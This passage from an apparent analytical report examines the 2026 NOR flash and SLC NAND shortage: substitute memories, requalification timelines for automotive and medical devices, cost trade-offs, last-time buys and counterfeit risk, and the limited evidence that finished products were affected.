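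Some buyers have to switch to larger-capacity chips because suppliers are discontinuing the small ones. Microchip, which sells small NOR chips, argued in Electronic Design's *Embedded Applications Rely on Small-Density NOR Flash Memory* that other suppliers were forcing designers onto larger parts. Suppliers can drop chips for lack of demand even during a shortage. In May 2026, Alliance Memory discontinued some industrial-grade NOR chips of 4Mb, 16Mb and 64Mb, citing "poor demands" in its *Product Discontinue Notification (PDN)* (2026), and listed alternatives.

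### Smaller firmware

A company can also shrink its software to fit a chip it can buy. Firmware that takes up 20 megabytes of a 256Mb (32-megabyte) NOR chip would have to shrink by a fifth to fit a 128Mb (16-megabyte) chip. Removing unused languages, fonts and pictures might be enough. Fleischer suggests planning cheaper versions of a product with fewer features and smaller sets of images.

Compression saves more space, but the processor has to unpack compressed code into working memory before running it, and a small device may not have enough. Dropping the spare copy of the software saves the most space but is the riskiest choice, because a failed update can then leave the device unable to start. A product whose software fills the chip when it ships also has no room for later security fixes.

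There is little evidence that companies redesigned hardware or lowered its specification in 2026 because of the NOR flash shortage. Qt, which sells software for small devices, warns in *RAM in Embedded Systems* that makers who can't find an approved flash chip may have to do one or the other, but it names no company that has.

### eMMC in place of raw NAND

With raw NAND, the product's own software has to correct errors, manage bad blocks and spread writes across the memory. In an eMMC package, a built-in controller does this, according to Micron's guide for designers. Switching to eMMC therefore simplifies the software, but the board has to change because eMMC uses a different interface and usually comes in a package with 153 solder balls. The processor must also be able to boot from eMMC.

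After that first redesign, changing suppliers again is much easier. Ezurio, which makes processor modules, approved two 16-gigabyte eMMC chips as interchangeable after comparing their specifications, according to its *Product Change Notification (PCN)* (2026).

Controllers still differ in how fast they wear out their cells. A controller moves old data to make room for new data, so it writes more data to the cells than the product sends. Redeweb gives four times the amount sent as a good target. If a new supplier's controller writes eight times the amount for the same work, the cells last half as long as they would at that target. The chip's own health record may give little warning because it changes only in steps of 10%.

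Supply is the bigger problem. Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux device production until at least mid 2027* reports that, according to Phison's chief executive, the price of an 8-gigabyte eMMC module had risen from $1.50 to $20 in a year by February 2026. In April, TrendForce described eMMC and its faster successor, UFS, as having the tightest supply of any NAND category. The maker of a router that needs 256 megabytes would also pay for far more memory than the router can use, since eMMC commonly starts at 4 gigabytes. For most products, switching to eMMC only made sense in 2026 if the old chip was going out of production anyway.

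### SLC NAND in place of NOR flash

Replacing NOR flash with SLC NAND changes how the device starts. The processor needs a built-in program that can read NAND, and many small processors don't have one. The device also needs enough working memory to hold code that it used to run directly from NOR flash. Engineers have to write or license a loader that corrects errors and skips bad blocks, and change the factory's programming equipment to skip bad blocks too.

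Infineon's test board for car displays has only 8 megabytes of working memory. With NAND, the processor would have to copy all its code into those 8 megabytes and load pictures a page at a time into the remaining space. If the code and pictures didn't fit, the designer would have to add DRAM, which was also scarce.

A poorly written NAND loader may work for years before it fails, because repeated reading can slowly disturb the charge in nearby cells. The software has to check even data that never changes and rewrite it before too many bits go wrong, which software written for NOR rarely does.

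The change could still save money. Winbond claims that serial NAND costs roughly half as much per bit as large NOR flash. If that was true at the start of 2026, TrendForce's first-half price rises would have brought serial NAND to between 52% and 63% of the NOR price by the end of June. But SLC NAND will probably stay scarce for longer than NOR flash, so a company that finishes this redesign in late 2027 may find the new chip harder to buy than the old one.

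### MRAM and ReRAM

MRAM stores a bit as the direction of a tiny magnet, and ReRAM stores it as the electrical resistance of a thin film. Neither has to erase a block before writing. Weebit Nano's *When Memory Shortages Change Architecture Decisions* (2026) argues that the shortage strengthens the case for building memory into the processor instead of buying a separate flash chip. Weebit licenses ReRAM, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument is reasonable for new designs because a product that doesn't need an external NOR chip isn't directly affected by a shortage of them.

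Switching an existing product to built-in memory would require a new processor, and the maker would have to port and retest all the software. Built-in memory is also small. Renesas, for example, sells processors with one megabyte of MRAM, which is enough for a thermostat but not a car display. Separate MRAM chips can connect much like NOR flash, but they hold less and cost many times more per bit. They make sense for flight recorders and machine logs, where fast, almost unlimited writing justifies the price.

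### Approving a new chip for a car

A company that wants to replace one maker's 512Mb NOR chip with another's in its instrument clusters normally considers only chips that have already passed AEC-Q100, the car industry's stress tests for chips, because the whole programme can take six months or more. In one test, the chip maker runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none may fail. For flash chips, it also writes and erases them repeatedly, then tests how well they keep data.

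The company's engineers then adapt the software and test the chip at the extremes of voltage and temperature, which takes one to three months. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, they also have to work out whether the change could cause a dangerous fault, such as a missing brake warning. Next they test complete clusters for heat, vibration, humidity and radio interference. This usually takes another three to six months.

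Finally, the company goes through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP). It makes a trial run on the real production line, normally at least 300 parts in a row, and sends the car maker samples, measurements and an updated analysis of possible failures. Approval often takes one to three months. Altogether, getting a new NOR chip into a car typically takes nine to eighteen months, including delays between steps. If the company approved two chips when it first designed the cluster, it can switch between them in weeks.

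Companies that stay with the same supplier may have to do some of this too, because a move to a finer process changes the chip even if the part keeps its name. Chip makers announce such changes under a standard from JEDEC, the industry's standards body. Customers should acknowledge a notice within 30 days, and not responding counts as acceptance, according to Analog Devices' *Product/Process Change Notice — 2026-0033* (2026). Car-parts makers have staff who watch for these notices, but a small company could miss one and receive a chip it has never tested.

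### Approving a new chip for a medical device

The maker of an infusion pump manages a change of memory chip itself, under quality rules that regulators enforce through inspections. In the United States, those rules have incorporated the international quality standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. The company opens a formal change record and uses the risk standard ISO 14971 to assess how seriously each chip fault could harm a patient; a corrupted dose limit, for example, is far worse than a slow start.

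Engineers then test the new chip and any changed software, following IEC 62304, the standard for medical software. They also decide which, if any, of the electrical safety and interference tests in the IEC 60601 series to repeat. A new flash chip can emit slightly different radio noise, but it doesn't affect the insulation around the mains supply. This work commonly takes three to nine months.

The company also has to decide whether it needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. The agency's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* covers most moderate-risk devices. A company has to file again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. If the new chip does the same job and tests find no new risk, the company can usually record its reasoning and start using the chip. Rewriting the start-up software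 to work with NAND is more likely to need a filing.

If a chip change requires new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, but that excludes time the company spends answering questions, so five months is more realistic. Implants and other high-risk devices face stricter rules. In the European Union, an outside certification body may have to approve a substantial change. A simple chip swap therefore often takes less time for a medical device than for a car, while a redesign can easily take more than a year.

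### Why a home router can change sooner

A router maker does not have to complete a PPAP or show that the change is safe for patients. It can load its firmware onto the new chip, run some routers at high temperature for a few weeks, switch them on and off thousands of times, and then begin production. Changing the flash chip does not alter the radio circuits, so the maker rarely has to repeat all the radio tests.

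Router software is also more adaptable. Most routers run Linux, which supports hundreds of flash chips, and many serial NOR chips store a table of their size and commands that the software can read. A factory can therefore fit whichever approved chip arrives. The maker can often fix later faults over the internet if the router still starts.

Broadband companies that supply routers to their customers may test each change themselves, which can add months. A second flash supplier also doesn't help a router maker that is waiting for DRAM.

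### What a fourfold price rise costs

Rand Technology, a chip broker, says NOR flash often adds a few dollars or less to the cost of a system. The example below uses illustrative figures, not market quotes.

A company makes motor controllers that sell for $600 each and contain a single 256Mb NOR chip, which cost $1.50 in January 2026. If the chip's price rises fourfold to $6.00, the extra $4.50 is 0.75% of the controller's selling price. The company makes 100 controllers a day for 240 days a year, so it would pay an extra $108,000 a year.

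If the chips run out and customers buy from a competitor, the company loses the $250 it normally keeps from each sale after paying for parts. That comes to $25,000 for each day the line is stopped. Just over four stopped days would cost the company as much as a year of higher chip prices.

If four in five customers are willing to wait, lost sales fall to $5,000 a day. Idle staff might add $6,000, for a total of $11,000. About ten lost days would then match the year's extra chip cost. Either way, the company should worry much more about getting chips than about their price. Spending $30,000 to approve a second supplier is worth it if it prevents three lost days.

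Makers of cheap products are less able to absorb higher chip prices. If a $25 smart plug contains a 20-cent NOR chip, a fourfold price rise adds 60 cents, or 2.4% of the selling price, which could be a large part of the maker's profit. But the plug uses a small chip, and prices for small chips have probably risen less than fourfold.

### Buying ahead instead of switching

A company can avoid or postpone a redesign by stocking up on the chips it already uses. When a part is going out of production, this is called a last-time buy. The company has to estimate how many products it will make and repair over several years, then add extra chips to cover assembly faults. If it buys too few, it will have to redesign later.

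Buyers of products built from a chip can face an earlier order deadline than the chip maker's own. Swissbit builds storage products from Kioxia flash. Kioxia's March notice covered bare wafers as well as finished chips, according to SemiMedia (2026). On 17 April, Swissbit (2026) told its customers to order by 15 September, two weeks before Kioxia's deadline, and set final shipments for April 2027, about 20 months before Kioxia's. By December 2026, both order deadlines had passed, as had the one for the SLC NAND and NOR parts in Micron's January notice.

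For parts still in production, a company can hold buffer stock. A six-month supply for the motor controllers would be 12,000 chips, or $72,000 at $6 each. If the price then fell by half, the company would have overpaid by $36,000, about what it would lose in a day and a half without production if customers didn't wait. Fleischer also supports holding stock for products with long lives, since a stock of memory can cost less than redesigning a board. Buying early also helped. In March 2026, Fleischer found Macronix's 4Gb and 8Gb SLC NAND still available from large distributors, but by July TrendForce was reporting a severe shortage.

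An ordinary order may not protect the buyer from a price increase. The Chinese supplier Giantec raised its NOR flash prices by 25% from 6 July 2026, including for orders it had accepted but not yet delivered, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese NOR Flash supplier Giantec raises prices 25%* (2026). A long-term agreement should therefore fix the quantity and the price, or at least a formula for the price. It should also cover what happens if the supplier delivers late or changes the chip.

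Some suppliers promise to keep making a part for years. Macronix offers up to ten years for selected flash chips, including a year's notice before last orders and another year for deliveries. Like Infineon's programme, its promise doesn't reserve chips for any particular customer.

### The risk of buying from brokers

Companies that can't get chips from the maker or an authorised distributor often turn to brokers. Flash suits counterfeiters, according to the broker PCX, because a bad chip can accept a program and work normally at first. Some counterfeits are used chips recovered from scrap electronics, and others have markings that overstate their capacity or speed. PCX benefits from fear of counterfeits because it sells hard-to-find chips and screening for them, but the way flash wears out supports its warning, since a cell that has used most of its P/E cycles can still hold data when tested.

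A buyer can catch a falsely labeled capacity by writing different data to every address and reading it all back. If a 256Mb chip carries a 512Mb label, the second half of the data usually overwrites the first. Worn chips are harder to spot, though they often take longer to erase than new ones. PCX also recommends X-rays, or opening a few chips to compare them with a genuine one. A laboratory may charge thousands of dollars for these inspections, which is reasonable for 10,000 chips but not for 200.

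The motor-controller company might pay a broker $30 for a chip that saves a $250 sale. But if 2% of those chips failed in customers' factories, and each failure cost $2,000 in repairs and travel, the failures would add $40 per chip, bringing the total to $70 before any damage to the company's reputation. If more than 11% of the chips failed, the company would, on average, lose money on the sales it saved.

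### What happened to finished products in 2026

Memory shortages clearly affected electronics in 2026, but there seems to be no well-documented case of a company delaying, repricing or redesigning a finished product specifically because of NOR flash or SLC NAND. The closest case is the developer who couldn't find a 512Mb NOR chip in August, but that product was still being designed.

Network equipment has the most reported trouble. In June, shortages of memory and passive components (simple parts, such as capacitors, that surround the chips) were already delaying customers' purchasing schedules, according to *Networking demand stays resilient in 3Q26* (Jing, 2026). Three weeks later, *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) also reported a shortage of circuit boards. Taiwanese makers then shipped fewer Wi-Fi routers in the third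 quarter, normally a busy season, according to *記憶體漲潮攪局傳統旺季 台廠3Q26 Wi-Fi Router出貨不增反減* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Revenue at Zyxel, a Taiwanese maker of network equipment, fell 11.4% from the second quarter, which Jing attributes to rising memory and component prices and weaker spending by telecom companies in *AI squeezes chip component capacity as Zyxel flags longer lead times* (2026).

These reports don't separate NOR flash or SLC NAND from other memory, and DRAM probably caused most of the problems they describe. In *Chipsets still in short supply*, Forrester (2026) cites a consultant who says broadband equipment depends on DDR4 DRAM. Counterpoint Research's *600% Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos’ Broadband Router, Set-Top Box Supply* (2026) found that memory's share of a router's parts cost had risen from 3% to more than 20% in a year, but that figure combines DRAM and NAND.

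Ubiquiti added a memory surcharge to some network products in April, according to HotHardware's *Memory Surcharges Hit Tech Buyers*, and Peplink raised the prices of some routers in June, according to 5Gstore's *Peplink Price Increases Coming June 1, 2026* (2026). Neither company attributed its increase to a particular chip. CNX Software's *Electronic components price and lead time increases announced across the board* (2026) reports that a SONOFF smart-home hub went from $54.99 to $69.90 in February, but the hub contains a gigabyte of DDR4 and 8 gigabytes of eMMC, so the shortage of NOR flash and SLC NAND may not explain the increase.

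Redesigns mostly involved eMMC. Toradex, a Swiss maker of processor modules, replaced a Kingston eMMC chip with one from Micron. *Product Change Notification PCN Apalis iMX8QP 2GB WB V1.1E* (2026) sets 31 December 2026 as the last order date for the old version. Toradex could supply only a few samples of another module because eMMC was in short supply, according to *PCN 00891000 Verdin iMX95 Hexa 8GB WB IT V1.0A*.

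PINE64, which sells inexpensive open-source hardware, stopped making all its Linux devices until at least mid-2027. It's FOSS's *PINE64 is Halting its Linux Hardware Line* reports that the company kept selling simpler products, including the PineTime watch, because they don't use the same memory chips. The PineTime contains a 32Mb NOR chip, so at least one everyday product that depends on small NOR flash was still on sale when products that needed DRAM and eMMC were not.

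Car makers also ran short of chips, but again there is no clear link to flash. A Fiat factory stood idle in November for lack of chips, according to mobiFlip's *Sehen wir eine neue Chipkrise in der Automobilbranche?* (2026), which doesn't identify the chips. In the same week, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia said it was "totally oversubscribed" as other suppliers moved capacity to AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other basic parts, not memory.

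Marco Mezger of the memory company Neumonda warned in Evertiq's *Will there be no tech under the Christmas tree this year?* (2026) that some gifts would be late, scarce or more expensive, and blamed DDR4 and NAND in general.

The headline claim of Stokel-Walker's article, that undersupply of NOR flash and SLC NAND threatens everyday electronics, is therefore weakly supported for home products. Some delays have probably gone unreported, because companies tend to blame "memory" without naming the type, and a firm that makes 3,000 factory controllers a year has little reason to announce that 400 are late. But if these chips had stopped production at many large manufacturers, at least a few of those companies would probably have named them in their results, as Zyxel did with memory. The threat is more credible for industrial and medical products, because their makers can't change parts quickly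 and may be relying on stock they bought in 2026.
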